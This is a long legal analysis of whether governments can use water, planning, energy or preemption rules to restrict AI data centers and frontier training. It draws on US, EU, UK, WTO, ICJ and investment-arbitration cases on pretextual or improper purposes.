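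Building a data center is an earlier activity in the same sense, with the later one being what a model trained there can do. Ginsburg's reasoning would help a state that restricts construction, and Gorsuch's would help it even more, while Roberts's would let the developer use everything the bill's sponsors had said about AI. Morgan Lewis (2019) noted that the split could return in cases about the motives of legislatures or the executive. The justices' positions in the census case, decided ten days after the uranium case, were fairly consistent with that split. Roberts wrote the opinion that looked past Ross's stated reason, and Gorsuch, Thomas and Kavanaugh dissented from that part.

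### Tritium in the Hudson

New York's legislators were much more careful than Vermont's. Holtec, which is dismantling the closed Indian Point nuclear plant, planned to release treated water containing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, into the Hudson River. It estimated the public's exposure from such releases at about a thousandth of the safety limit. State Senator Peter Harckham first introduced a bill against "radiological pollution" and justified it partly by the risk to health. He and Assembly Member Dana Levenberg then introduced a different bill, with findings only about economic harm, such as falling property values. The second bill became law in August 2023 and banned any radioactive discharge into the Hudson from dismantling a nuclear plant.

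In *Holtec International et al v. The State Of New York*, Judge Karas struck the law down in September 2025. He first asked whether New York had passed it for safety reasons. The sponsors had admitted that property values would fall because people feared radiation, so the economic reason depended on the safety one. Karas called the question "a close call" but accepted the economic purpose. He refused to hold the abandoned bill against the legislature. He also contrasted New York's sponsors, who openly tried to stay within the Supreme Court's rules, with Vermont's legislators, who had hidden their real concern.

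He then applied a second test, from *English v. General Electric* (1990), which doesn't depend on purpose. Federal law also preempts a state law that has a "direct and substantial effect" on a nuclear operator's decisions about radiation safety. New York's law failed this test, despite the careful drafting that got it past the first, because it took away a disposal method that federal regulators accept and Holtec would have to find another. It didn't matter that the alternatives might be just as safe.

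New York appealed in October 2025 (Goldberg, 2025, *NY Appeals Ruling That Nuke Discharge Law Is Preempted*). Engineering News-Record reported on June 23, 2026, that the Second Circuit would soon hear the case (*Holtec's Indian Point Nuclear Plant Cleanup Awaits Crucial Water Release Verdict*), and the court doesn't appear to have ruled since. *Why Nuclear Licensees Must Watch 2nd Circ.'s Holtec Review* (Averbach, 2026) describes the question before the court as whether a state can ban a discharge even when the plant follows its federal license.

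A similar dispute in Massachusetts has gone better for the state so far. Regulators there refused to let Holtec discharge water from the closed Pilgrim plant into Cape Cod Bay, relying on a law that protects the bay from industrial waste in general. *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water* (Barnes, 2026) reported that Holtec lost an appeal in September 2026. A general environmental law is probably easier to defend than one written for a single company's radioactive water, because the state can show that the law binds others too. Massachusetts may still face the argument that defeated New York, since its refusal also removes one way to dispose of the water.

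### Does federal law preempt state AI-safety rules?

The nuclear cases do not yet govern data centers because no federal statute appears to reserve AI safety for federal regulators. States have legislated on AI safety openly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. A state that can regulate dangerous models directly has little need to disguise an AI law as a water law. Towns and permitting agencies have much more reason to do so because their powers are narrower.

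Federal politicians have tried to limit state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year restriction on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to draft a federal law that would preempt them. An executive order can't preempt a state law just by announcing a policy. In a related ruling in August 2026, a federal court held that the Clean Air Act preempted New York's climate superfund law. According to Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026), EPA's withdrawal of its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public didn't matter, because preemption depends on the framework Congress enacted and not on how an agency uses its powers.

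Trump's order also said the draft law should leave in place lawful state rules on AI computing and data-center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. If Congress adopted that division, it would control the safety of models while the states kept control of buildings. Courts would then have to decide whether a state had used its power over buildings to regulate models, a question very close to the one about uranium mining.

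| State law | Preempted now? | Preempted if Congress reserved AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on sites above 20 MW, after a debate about the grid | No | Probably not |
| The same pause, after a debate about human extinction | No | Unclear, since the justices disagree about motive |
| Ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP | Probably not | Almost certainly |

Even the first of these laws could be vulnerable under the effects test. A developer might argue that a construction pause directly affects its safety decisions, because a shortage of computing power forces it to cut back on safety testing. That argument seems weak, since the developer could cut something else. But for Karas it was enough that New York's law changed how Holtec had to make a safety decision, without proof that the law made anyone less safe.

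### Developers' suits against moratoria

Local governments adopted 80 data-center moratoria in June 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a count cited by Arnold & Porter. Developers have begun to sue. By mid-August no court had ruled on whether any of the challenged moratoria was lawful, but some local governments had withdrawn theirs or settled. One of these suits was RCM Hill's against Hill County, Texas, which was probably in a weak position because Texas counties have no general zoning power. Elsewhere a settlement may show only that a small county couldn't afford the lawsuit.

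A developer's simplest claim is that the local government lacked authority. Developers have sued Chatham County, North Carolina, and Urbana, Ohio, among others, and in several such cases they argue that state law doesn't allow the moratorium or that officials skipped the required notice and hearing. In 2026 a Virginia court invalidated three rezonings for data centers on procedural grounds, because the county had advertised the proposed ordinances before the public could read them. A county that rushes through an emergency moratorium gives the developer the same kind of argument, and a judge can rule for the developer on that ground without considering AI.

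Developers also claim that a moratorium takes their property without compensation. In the leading case, *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), a planning agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it planned how to protect the lake. The Supreme Court held six to three that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking. A judge has to weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected to build, and the character of the government's action. A developer that could still farm or sell the land would usually lose.

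But the Court also suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism, and it left room for a different result where an agency was merely stalling. Extending the typical one-year data-center moratorium would take it past that limit, and the county's real purpose can then matter. If the county adopted the moratorium because of noise but a year later has not measured any or drafted a decibel limit, a judge may well conclude that it was stalling. Even then, the usual remedy for a taking is money, so a rich county could in theory pay and keep the moratorium.

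Some developers allege violations of due process and equal protection. A developer with a valid permit may have a property right that the county can't cancel without a fair procedure. A developer that has only applied for a permit has a much weaker claim. If it argues that the moratorium is irrational, the court will normally accept any legitimate reason that could support the moratorium. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a case about cable television, the Supreme Court held that the reason need not have actually motivated the legislature. A city council that cared only about AI could therefore defend its moratorium by citing concerns about the electric grid.

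Retaliation claims are different because they depend on officials' actual motives. Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing has sued the city of Imperial, California, alleging among other things that officials retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. To win, a company generally has to show that officials punished it for speaking out, petitioning or suing. The officials can answer that they would have made the same decision anyway. Acting out of fear of a dangerous model isn't retaliation in this sense, though a company might try to argue that a city is punishing speech if it objects to what a model will say.

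### A water permit refused by people who fear AI

Suppose the company's 100 MW site would cool its servers by evaporating water and needs a state permit to pump two million liters of groundwater a day. That is roughly the figure Arnold & Porter gives for a large data center. The director of the state water agency has said in speeches that companies like this one may build something that kills everybody. The agency refuses the permit and discusses only water in its written decision.

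In the strong version, the agency's hydrologists have calculated that the pumping would empty forty household wells in a dry year. They finished their report before the director gave the speeches. The agency refused a bottling plant of the same size two years ago. It invites the data-center company to apply again with air cooling.

A court would almost certainly uphold this refusal. The speeches show that the director had another motive, but the water evidence supports the decision on its own. The company could also argue that the director was biased, but in *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948) the Supreme Court let federal trade commissioners judge a pricing system that they had already told Congress was illegal. An official can hold strong views about an industry and still decide a case fairly. A promise to an audience that this company would never get a permit would be more serious. A court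 might then order someone else to decide the application, though that person would still have to consider the same forty wells.

In the weak version, the water table has been rising for years. The agency's staff recommended approval, but the director overruled them in two pages and ignored the company's offer to use air cooling. In the same month, the agency renewed a permit for a brewery that pumps three million liters a day from the same aquifer.

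The company would probably win this case without proving anything about the director's motives, because the decision doesn't fit the evidence and the agency hasn't explained why it treated the brewery differently. The director's speeches alone show only that the director worries about AI, but together with the overruled staff and the brewery they could persuade a judge to order the release of internal emails. If the director had asked the staff to find "a water reason," the case would closely resemble the census case.

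Even if the company won, it would normally get a new decision rather than a permit. The agency could do a proper study and refuse again, or it could grant the permit. An agency can reverse itself in either direction if it justifies the change. In August 2026 the Second Circuit upheld a water permit that New York had granted to a gas pipeline after earlier refusing it, because the regulators had justified their reversal, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs NY Water Permit For Pipeline Project*.

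Preemption wouldn't affect either refusal now. If Congress reserved AI safety for federal regulators, the weak refusal would be even more vulnerable, because the company could argue that it was an AI regulation in disguise. The strong refusal should survive because it barely affects any decision about AI safety, since the company could install air cooling and still train the model the director was worried about.

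## How do European and British courts treat misuse of a power?

The EU treaties list misuse of powers among the grounds for annulling an act, but companies rarely prove it. The Court of Justice's *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), usually called *FEDESA*, shows why. Animal-drug companies challenged a ban on giving five hormones to farm animals. The EU said it wanted to remove differences between national laws and reassure people about their meat, but the companies said its real aim was to shrink the beef surplus. The court held that an act is a misuse of powers only if "objective, relevant and consistent factors" show that its exclusive or main purpose was to achieve an unstated end, or to evade a procedure that the treaties prescribe.

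The companies lost even though their evidence was fairly good. Lawmakers had considered the surplus while preparing the ban but didn't mention it in the preamble. The court said that considering an aim does not make it the main one, and that reducing surpluses was a legitimate part of agricultural policy anyway.

A claimant therefore has to rank the purposes of a law that hundreds of members of the European Parliament and 27 governments may have supported for different reasons. EU policies also have such broad aims that an unstated purpose often falls within them. A claim is more likely to succeed against a decision that one body makes about one person. In *Giuffrida* (1976), the court annulled a recruitment competition that the Council had held only to promote a particular official.

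### One pipeline without an exemption

A company can lose a misuse-of-power case even if a law leaves it worse off than all its competitors. In 2019 the EU extended its gas-market rules to pipelines from non-EU countries, requiring their owners to let competitors use them. Pipelines finished before May 23, 2019 could apply for a derogation, and major new ones could apply for an exemption. Nord Stream 2, owned by Russia's Gazprom, was half-built and said it could get neither. It argued that lawmakers simply wanted to hinder its pipeline and protect gas transit through Ukraine.

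The General Court (2024), which hears most companies' challenges to EU acts, rejected this claim even assuming that no other pipeline was in the same position. It held that harm to a project doesn't prove an intention to harm it. The project had helped reveal wider problems in the gas market, which the law addressed. The politicians' statements that the company quoted also mentioned legitimate energy aims. Nord Stream 2 appealed in February 2025, according to the Official Journal's *Case C-118/25 P* (2025), and the appeal appears to be undecided.

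Slovakia has a stronger argument against the EU's 2026 regulation phasing out Russian gas. It argues that the regulation is really a sanction and should have been based on the treaty article on sanctions (*Case C-398/26*, Official Journal, 2026). Sanctions need unanimous approval from member governments, so Slovakia could have vetoed them. Nord Stream 2 has also sued and expressly alleges misuse of powers, according to MLex's *Nord Stream 2 contests ban on Russian gas imports at EU court* (2026). Hungary has brought a similar case, and *Could Hungary win its case against the EU's Russian gas ban?* (Gaal, 2026) reported that some legal experts thought it might have a chance. A ruling for either country would help a data-center company argue that an energy law was really about AI.

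### Limits that don't depend on motive

An EU law's legal basis is usually easier to attack than its purpose. The EU has only the powers that the treaties give it, so each law must rest on a treaty article that fits its aim and content. In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), Germany asked the Court of Justice to annul a directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising. The treaty did not let the EU harmonise national health laws, so lawmakers had relied on their power to improve the internal market. The court found that banning advertisements on ashtrays, parasols and cinema screens did not help trade in those products, and it annulled the whole directive.

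The court accepted that public health could be "a decisive factor" in a law that really did improve the market, and it said that some narrower bans would have been lawful, such as one on tobacco advertising in magazines and newspapers. The EU then passed a narrower directive, which the court upheld in 2006.

The European Commission has less freedom than the legislature. Parliament and the Council can let it fill in the details of a law through delegated acts, but those acts can't change the law's essential elements. *Dyson v Commission* (General Court, 2018) concerned a directive that required energy labels to inform buyers about consumption "during use". Under the Commission's rules implementing that directive, vacuum cleaners were tested with empty dust containers. Dyson argued that this misled buyers, because a machine can lose suction and use more energy as it fills with dust.

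The Commission replied that only tests on empty machines gave results that different laboratories could reproduce. The General Court annulled the rules anyway. If no reliable test with dust existed, the Commission could have proposed a change to the directive. Dyson won without having to show that anyone at the Commission had acted in bad faith.

EU measures must also be proportionate, which means they must suit their aim, use the least onerous suitable option, and not impose burdens out of proportion to the benefit. But where lawmakers must make complex policy choices, the courts intervene only if a measure is "manifestly inappropriate". In *FEDESA*, the Court of Justice accepted that an important aim could justify even substantial losses for some traders.

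### An efficiency standard that only training sites fail

Suppose some EU officials want to use an energy-efficiency standard to end frontier training in Europe. A modern training site could easily earn an A for power usage effectiveness, so the officials instead limit every large data center to 1 watt-hour for each request it answers from an outside user. A site that uses 97 GWh on a training run and answers 100 million requests in the same period fails, because it uses 970 watt-hours per request. Weather-forecasting supercomputers and film-rendering sites would also fail, so the officials exempt them.

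If the European Parliament and the Council passed this standard as a law, a company would find it hard to prove misuse of powers from the text alone. The company could point out that Nord Stream 2 could follow the gas rules and still earn a return, while a training site could meet this standard only by ceasing to be a training site. An email asking for "a formula that only catches training" would be much better evidence.

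The company's argument about legal basis would be stronger. The lawmakers' best defense is that the treaty article on energy covers both efficiency and energy saving, and closing any data center saves energy in the EU. But that doesn't explain why a wasteful rendering site may stay open while an efficient training site must close. The exemptions would also support a claim of unequal treatment.

The courts may overlook the choice of the wrong treaty article if the right one would have led to the same procedure. The AI Act rests mainly on the internal-market power, which uses the same procedure as most energy laws. Parliament and the Council could therefore try to add a limit on training to the AI Act openly. They would have to show that the limit improved the internal market, for example by preventing conflicting national rules. Safety could be a decisive factor in such a law, so they have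 little reason to disguise the limit as an energy law.

Hiding the real aim would also weaken the lawmakers' case on proportionality, because a court weighs a law's burdens against the aims they gave for it. If the preamble mentioned only energy, they couldn't easily justify closing training sites by pointing to the risk of a catastrophe. The company could also argue that a limit on wasted electricity would serve the stated aim while restricting the company much less. A law that openly cited safety would have a much more important aim, although the lawmakers would need evidence that training threatened safety.

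The Commission has more reason to disguise its aim, because it can't rewrite the AI Act alone, but it has less power to act. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the March draft of the label rules, describes the Commission's mandate as creating a scheme "for rating the sustainability of data centres". The Commission might try to give training sites a bad grade under this mandate, but it couldn't close them. Even the bad grade would be vulnerable to Dyson's argument, because counting requests is a poor way to measure the sustainability of a site that isn't meant to answer any.

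Any of these challenges could take years. Dyson sued in October 2013 and won in November 2018, after the labels had been compulsory for four years. Suing doesn't automatically suspend an EU rule, so a company in the middle of a 100-day training run would have to ask for interim relief.

### Improper purpose in Britain

British judges ask whether a public body used its power for the purpose Parliament intended. They work out that purpose from the whole statute, even if the words seem to give the official a free choice. In *Padfield* (1968), dairy farmers in south-east England complained that a milk-marketing scheme underpaid them. The Minister of Agriculture refused to send their complaint to an investigating committee, partly because people would expect him to follow its advice. The House of Lords held that he had to use his discretion to promote the Act's policy, not to avoid embarrassment.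 The committee eventually supported the farmers, but the minister declined to act on its report.

*Wheeler v. Leicester City Council* (1985) arose after three players from Leicester's rugby club joined an England tour of South Africa under apartheid. The club opposed apartheid but would not condemn the tour as strongly as the council wanted, so the council barred it from a city recreation ground for a year. The House of Lords accepted that the council could consider race relations when managing its land, but held that it could not punish the club, which had broken no law, for declining to adopt the council's views. A council that withdrew a benefit from an AI company because the company wouldn't denounce frontier training would be open to the same challenge.

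*R v. Somerset County Council, ex parte Fewings* (1995) concerned a council that banned deer hunting on land it owned in the Quantock Hills, mainly because councillors thought hunting was cruel. The council held the land under a statute that required it to manage the land for the benefit of the area. The Court of Appeal struck the ban down by two votes to one because the councillors had never considered that requirement. Sir Thomas Bingham, in the majority, did not think cruelty was necessarily irrelevant, so the council might have lawfully adopted the same ban if it had considered whether the ban would benefit the area.

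The Localism Act 2011 gave English councils more freedom as landowners. They may now do most things a private individual may do, so a council might lawfully refuse to lease its own land for AI training. It does not have that freedom when it decides a planning application for somebody else's land.

### A planning condition on training

The limits on English planning conditions come from *Newbury District Council v. Secretary of State for the Environment*, a House of Lords decision about two aircraft hangars. A condition must serve a planning purpose and no ulterior one, fairly and reasonably relate to the development, and not be so unreasonable that no reasonable authority would impose it. The Lords found that a condition requiring the hangars' removal did not relate closely enough to the permission to use them as warehouses.

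The UK Supreme Court applied these criteria to a 500 kW wind turbine in Gloucestershire in *R (on the application of Wright) v Resilient Energy Severndale Ltd* (2019). The developer had promised 4% of the turbine's turnover to a fund for community projects. The council counted the promise in the turbine's favour and made it part of the permission. A local resident challenged the decision and won in three courts. Lord Sales, who later dissented in *Finch*, wrote that a planning purpose must relate to the character of the use of land. The donation did not change how anyone used the land, so the developer was in effect trying to buy permission.

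Suppose the company applies to build its 100 MW site in England, and the council approves it on condition that nobody uses more than 10^25 FLOP there to train any one AI model. The council's best precedent is a 2010 case about a fast-food shop near a school in east London. The court held that the council could consider children's healthy eating, because selling fast food is a use of land. The council in our example could argue that training AI is also a use of land, and that the model's danger is a reason to restrict the training.

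The company would probably win. In *Wright*, the court repeated an older rule that planners should look at the character of the use and "not the particular purpose of a particular occupier." Neighbours can't tell a site that trains models from one that renders films, but they can tell a takeaway from a bookshop by things such as smells, litter and schoolchildren buying chips.

A government policy against large training runs would not necessarily make the council's FLOP limit lawful. In *Wright* the UK Supreme Court refused to let policy statements widen the legal meaning of a planning consideration. Policy can, however, affect whether a condition is reasonable. In 1974 the Court of Appeal struck down conditions reserving new homes for people on a council's housing list, but after national policy changed, affordable-housing conditions became common. The housing conditions already concerned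 how people used the land. The council would have to show that its FLOP limit does too before policy could help.

National planning policy also says conditions should be precise and enforceable. A planning officer can measure noise at the fence but has no ordinary way to count FLOP. The council could lawfully limit noise from the cooling equipment if it had evidence of a problem. If the limit left the company with 40 MW, the company could still complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days.

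A voluntary pledge would run into the same difficulty. If the company offered to keep its training runs small and the council counted that in the site's favour, an opponent could argue that the company had bought permission with a promise unrelated to land use. A court might then quash the whole permission, as in *Wright*. Challenging a condition is also risky for the company, because if the condition is unlawful but was essential to the permission, the court may quash both.

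### When officials have more than one purpose

British courts allow a lawful decision to have an extra benefit. In *Westminster Corporation v. London and North Western Railway* (1905), a council with power to build public lavatories put them underground, with a passage that also let people cross the street. The railway company said the council really wanted the passage. The House of Lords upheld the project because the council had genuinely set out to provide lavatories.

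Later judges were stricter where an improper aim had influenced the decision. In 1988 the London borough of Lewisham was boycotting Shell's products because of the company's links with South Africa. The court accepted that improving local race relations was a proper aim, but the council also wanted to pressure Shell into cutting those links. The court ruled the boycott unlawful because that second aim had substantially influenced it.

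Suppose the director with mixed motives, who shut down the company's turbines over real fumes and missing permits, worked for an English council. In the EU courts, the company would have to show that the director acted mainly out of fear of the model. In England, it might need to show only that this fear substantially influenced the order. But under a 2015 reform, judges in England and Wales must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been substantially the same had the official acted lawfully. The director would have acted against a cement works too, but would probably have let it run at a reduced level. So the company might have a real case against the full shutdown, though it could not expect to run all its turbines.

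### Article 18 of the European Convention

Britain and every EU country are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 18 forbids them to restrict Convention rights for purposes the Convention doesn't allow. The leading case is *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), about a former prime minister in pre-trial detention. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the authorities had arrested him on reasonable suspicion of a crime. But officials later secretly took him from his cell and pressed him for information about a predecessor's death and a former president's finances. The court held that a state with both proper and improper purposes breaches Article 18 only if the improper one is predominant. By nine votes to eight, it found that getting this information had become the predominant purpose of his detention.

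Article 18 applies only together with another Convention right. In a permit dispute, that would probably be the right to property, under which states may control the use of property in the general interest. The company would have to exhaust its remedies in national courts before applying, and by then the training run would almost certainly be over. The company would also face a discouraging precedent. The Russian oil company Yukos alleged that the government had used tax enforcement to destroy it for political reasons. In 2011 the court rejected its Article 18 claim, although it found that some of the penalties and the way Russia had collected them violated the right to property.

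Even proof of a hidden motive might not help an AI company. A council that cites noise when it really fears a catastrophe is being dishonest, but preventing a catastrophe is plainly in the general interest. The company would do better to argue that the restriction put an excessive burden on its property.

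## How do trade, investment and international courts detect a disguised purpose?

International judges rarely read officials' emails and are reluctant to accuse a government of lying. They mostly infer a measure's purpose from its design, its fit with the stated aim, and how consistently the government applies it. A government can therefore lose over a badly designed rule even if its aim was sincere, or win despite a hidden motive if the stated aim justifies everything it did.

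### Shrimp, tyres and the two steps

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers trade in goods between members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It generally forbids import and export bans and discrimination against foreign products, but Article XX allows exceptions. A government that relies on an environmental exception has to pass two steps:

1. **Aim.** The measure must be "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", or relate to conserving exhaustible natural resources. A conservation measure must come with restrictions on the country's own production or consumption.
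2. **Application.** The government must not apply the measure in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail, or to "a disguised restriction on international trade".

The WTO's *Article XX General Exceptions* traces the second step to 1946, when the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg warned that governments often misused health rules to protect their own industries.

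In *US–Shrimp* (1998), a measure passed the first step and failed the second. The United States banned shrimp from countries that didn't make their trawlers use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape the nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The WTO's Appellate Body found "a close and real" relationship between the ban and the conservation of turtles, and noted that American trawlers had to use the devices too.

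But the United States also refused shrimp caught with the right devices if they came from a country without a certificate. The Appellate Body found this hard to reconcile with protecting turtles, and inferred that the United States was more concerned with making other governments copy its regulations. The United States had also given 14 countries around the Caribbean three years to adapt but other countries only four months, and had negotiated seriously with only some countries. The United States later made its guidelines more flexible, and in 2001 the Appellate Body rejected Malaysia's renewed challenge (Pruzin 2001).

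A government that applies a measure inconsistently may lose even if its reason was innocent. In *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007), Brazil had banned imports of used tyres with new treads because they soon become waste, and piles of waste tyres catch fire and breed mosquitoes that carry dengue. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary because it contributed materially to reducing these dangers, and the alternatives had their own risks or could deal with only a limited number of tyres.

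However, Brazil exempted some tyres from its partners in the South American trade bloc MERCOSUR, although those tyres were just as bad for health. Brazil was legally obliged to do so because a MERCOSUR tribunal had ruled against the ban. According to the Center for Inter-legality Research, the Appellate Body still ruled against Brazil because the reason for the exemption had nothing to do with dengue or fires. Brazilian courts had also let local companies import used tyres to retread. InforMEA, a database of environmental law, reports that the Appellate Body found that both exceptions made the ban arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and a disguised restriction on trade.

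A government that banned imported AI servers to save electricity, but exempted a neighbour's servers that used just as much, would have Brazil's problem. If it also banned domestic servers because it secretly feared AI, the second step would help a complainant much less, because that step guards against discrimination and protectionism, and fear of AI is neither. The government would still have to show that the ban actually conserved something. It could instead openly defend the ban as necessary to protect human life, if it had the evidence.

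The export ban in the Senate moratorium bill would raise a similar issue, because it depends on whether other countries have comparable laws, as the shrimp ban did. The United States would probably invoke the GATT's separate national security exception, which it says WTO panels can't review.

### Computing is a service

Renting out chips is a service, so the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) matters more to data centers than the GATT does. PACER Plus' *General Agreement on Trade in Services* lists four ways of supplying a service. One is supplying it from one country into another, as when a French company rents chips in a Canadian data center. Another is supplying it through a commercial presence abroad, as when a Canadian company builds a data center in France.

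IISD's *Environmental exceptions* points out that the GATS has an exception for protecting life and health but none for conserving natural resources. In a comment on Opinio Juris' *GATT/GATS and the General Exceptions Quandry* (2010), Matt Schaefer, who teaches trade law, notes that a 1990 draft included a conservation exception in brackets, but very few delegations supported it. A government defending a limit on data centers' water use would therefore have to prove that the limit was necessary for life or health. That would be fairly easy if the pumping threatened drinking wells, but harder if the government only wanted to save water for later.

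The second step is much the same as in the GATT. Bartels, a trade-law scholar, observes that this step has decided several disputes. In *US–Gambling* (2005), for example, the United States defended its laws against online betting as necessary to protect public morals. The defense failed only because the United States couldn't show that it treated domestic companies taking bets on horse races the same way as foreign ones.

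A government may not need an exception. The main GATS duties on market access and equal treatment apply only to services that a country has agreed to open. The GATS ban on limiting the quantity of a service also doesn't cover limits on the inputs to that service. Electricity and water are inputs to computing, so a cap on either probably wouldn't breach the ban, but a limit on the number of data centers might.

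When governments do need an exception, they usually lose. Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of trade agreements, counted two successes in 48 attempts over the WTO's first 26 years. That probably understates how many environmental rules are lawful, since governments tend to challenge the weakest ones. Companies can't bring WTO cases themselves. The Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing government can often block a ruling by appealing.

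### Whaling for research

The clearest test of purpose comes from the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The whaling convention lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", even during the moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan used this exception for JARPA II, an Antarctic program that began in 2005. Australia sued, and in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) the court ruled twelve to four that the permits did not qualify.

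Australia's evidence of motive included a Japanese official's 1983 statement that the government wanted to ensure that whaling could "continue in some form or another." The ICJ didn't base its decision on such remarks. It asked whether the program involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. Japan had to explain the objective basis for the permits it issued. The judges did not ask whether the research was important or whether Japan had chosen the best method.

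They accepted that JARPA II broadly involved research, but the numbers didn't fit its aims:

- Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales a year, roughly double the number in its previous program, although the two programs had similar aims.
- It planned to kill 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. By its own calculations, these samples were too small to provide the information it wanted.
- It killed 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13, and no humpbacks at all. It never changed its targets or objectives, and said the smaller catches could still produce useful results.
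- It had not studied whether it could kill fewer whales by using non-lethal methods more.
- After about 3,600 minke whales, it could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of them related to the program's objectives.

The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits. Japan started a smaller program in 2015, then left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

The ICJ also accepted that officials may have goals beyond research, but said that "the research objectives alone must be sufficient to justify the programme". This test is easier to apply than the EU's test for misuse of powers, because nobody has to decide which purpose mattered most.

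In his dissent, Judge Yusuf argued that reviewing a research plan was a job for the whaling commission's scientists, not the court. He also thought it made no sense to call the activities research and then deny that they were for research. The majority's position is coherent, since a government can do some research while killing far more whales than the research needs. But a court applying the majority's test can't easily tell a dishonest program from an incompetent one. Judge Abraham, also dissenting, read the majority as finding that the research purpose was not genuine, which is more than the majority expressly said.

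### Testing an energy limit on training

Imagine a treaty that lets governments restrict foreign data centers only "for purposes of energy conservation". A government then limits every training run to 50 GWh, saying that it needs to save electricity. A court following the whaling judgment could ask:

1. **Does the limit save energy?** A company that has to cancel a 97 GWh run can use the same chips to serve customers and consume the same 97 GWh. Unless the government also limits other computing, it may save nothing.
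2. **Where does the number come from?** The government should have a calculation that leads to roughly 50 GWh, made before it chose the limit.
3. **Did officials consider milder options?** They could have limited the whole site's consumption or required more efficient cooling.
4. **Does practice match the aim?** If the limit saves no electricity for three years and the government neither changes it nor measures the results, the stated aim becomes hard to believe.
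5. **Does saving energy justify the whole limit?** If the engineers' analysis supports 80 GWh, and officials chose 50 because they feared larger models, energy conservation doesn't justify the last 30.

This limit would probably fail at the first question. A cap on each site's total electricity use would do much better, whatever the officials thought about AI. The ICJ is unlikely to hear such a case because both countries must have accepted its jurisdiction, but other tribunals could borrow its reasoning.

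### A landfill in Mexico and a quarry in Canada

Investment treaties let a foreign company bring its own claim against a government before arbitrators. In ICSID's *Tecnicas Medioambientales Tecmed S.A. v. The United Mexican States* (2003), the Spanish company Tecmed had bought a hazardous-waste landfill in Hermosillo, Mexico. The previous operator's permit had no end date, but Tecmed's had to be renewed every year. Tecmed did not object to this when it received the permit, according to IISD's *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2018).

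In 1998, after local protests, Mexico's environmental agency refused to renew the landfill's permit. It cited violations at the site, but the arbitrators found none that seriously threatened health or the environment. Tecmed had also agreed to move the landfill. The arbitrators held that the company could expect officials to use environmental powers for the law's environmental and health goals, according to the ICSID award. They found that Mexico had expropriated the investment without compensation and treated the company unfairly. Tecmed had claimed about $52 million but won $5.5 million, the figure given in Legal Wires' *Case Study*.

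A data center with an annual water permit could be in much the same position. If the agency refused renewal because residents feared AI, and cited only a few late meter readings, the company could rely heavily on *Tecmed*. The company's case would be much weaker if the data center were draining the aquifer.

*Bilcon v. Canada* (2015) concerned an environmental review rather than a permit. American investors wanted to open a quarry and marine terminal at Whites Point, Nova Scotia. A review panel recommended rejection because the project conflicted with "community core values", and the federal and provincial governments followed its advice, IISD reports. The arbitrators found, by two votes to one, that Canada had breached the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). According to Canadian Manufacturing's *Canada loses 7-year NAFTA case over N.S. quarry dispute*, the review panel had relied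 on factors outside Canadian environmental law without telling the company. It had also failed to assess which significant effects would remain after the company's mitigation measures.

The dissenting arbitrator, Donald McRae, thought that the panel could consider effects on the community, and that any mistake about Canadian law was a matter for Canadian courts. This is a serious objection, because "community core values" can include real effects on how people live near a quarry. Fear of what an AI model might do in another country is further from the subject of an environmental review, so a panel that rejected a data center for that reason would be harder to defend.

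The investors sought more than $400 million but received $7 million plus interest, according to IAReporter's *Canada ordered to pay 7 million for botched environmental review*. They had not proved that a proper review would have approved the quarry. The chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $138 million at the prices used earlier. A government determined to stop a run could easily afford an award the size of *Bilcon*'s, though a company with a finished site could prove much larger losses.

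Governments sometimes win these cases because evidence supports the rule. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company alleged that California had banned a gasoline additive to help American ethanol producers, not to protect groundwater. The arbitrators rejected the claim, partly because the state had acted on a university study that went through public hearings and peer review.

### When a foreign data-center company could sue

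To bring an investment claim against a foreign government, a company needs a treaty between its home country and the host country that allows such claims. It also needs a real investment, such as land or a local subsidiary, and a loss that the government caused. An American company can't bring this kind of claim against the United States.

Bilcon's owners couldn't bring the same claim today either, because NAFTA's replacement removed such claims between the United States and Canada. Construction Links quotes a Canadian official as saying this strengthened the government's right to regulate. A Korean company with a data center in Texas could still sue under the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea. But under that agreement, as under many newer ones, a non-discriminatory measure to protect health, safety or the environment is only rarely an expropriation. A rule openly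 adopted for safety might therefore be easier to defend than a water rule with no evidence about water.

### Evidence of a genuine environmental purpose

The same features of a rule would help a government in all three settings, though the legal tests differ.

| Feature | Trade | ICJ | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule fits its stated aim | Turtle devices reduced turtle deaths | Japan's sample sizes didn't fit its research | Mexico's refusal responded to protests more than pollution |
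| Officials apply it consistently | Brazil exempted equally harmful tyres | Japan kept its targets despite much smaller catches | Canada's panel departed from the usual standard |
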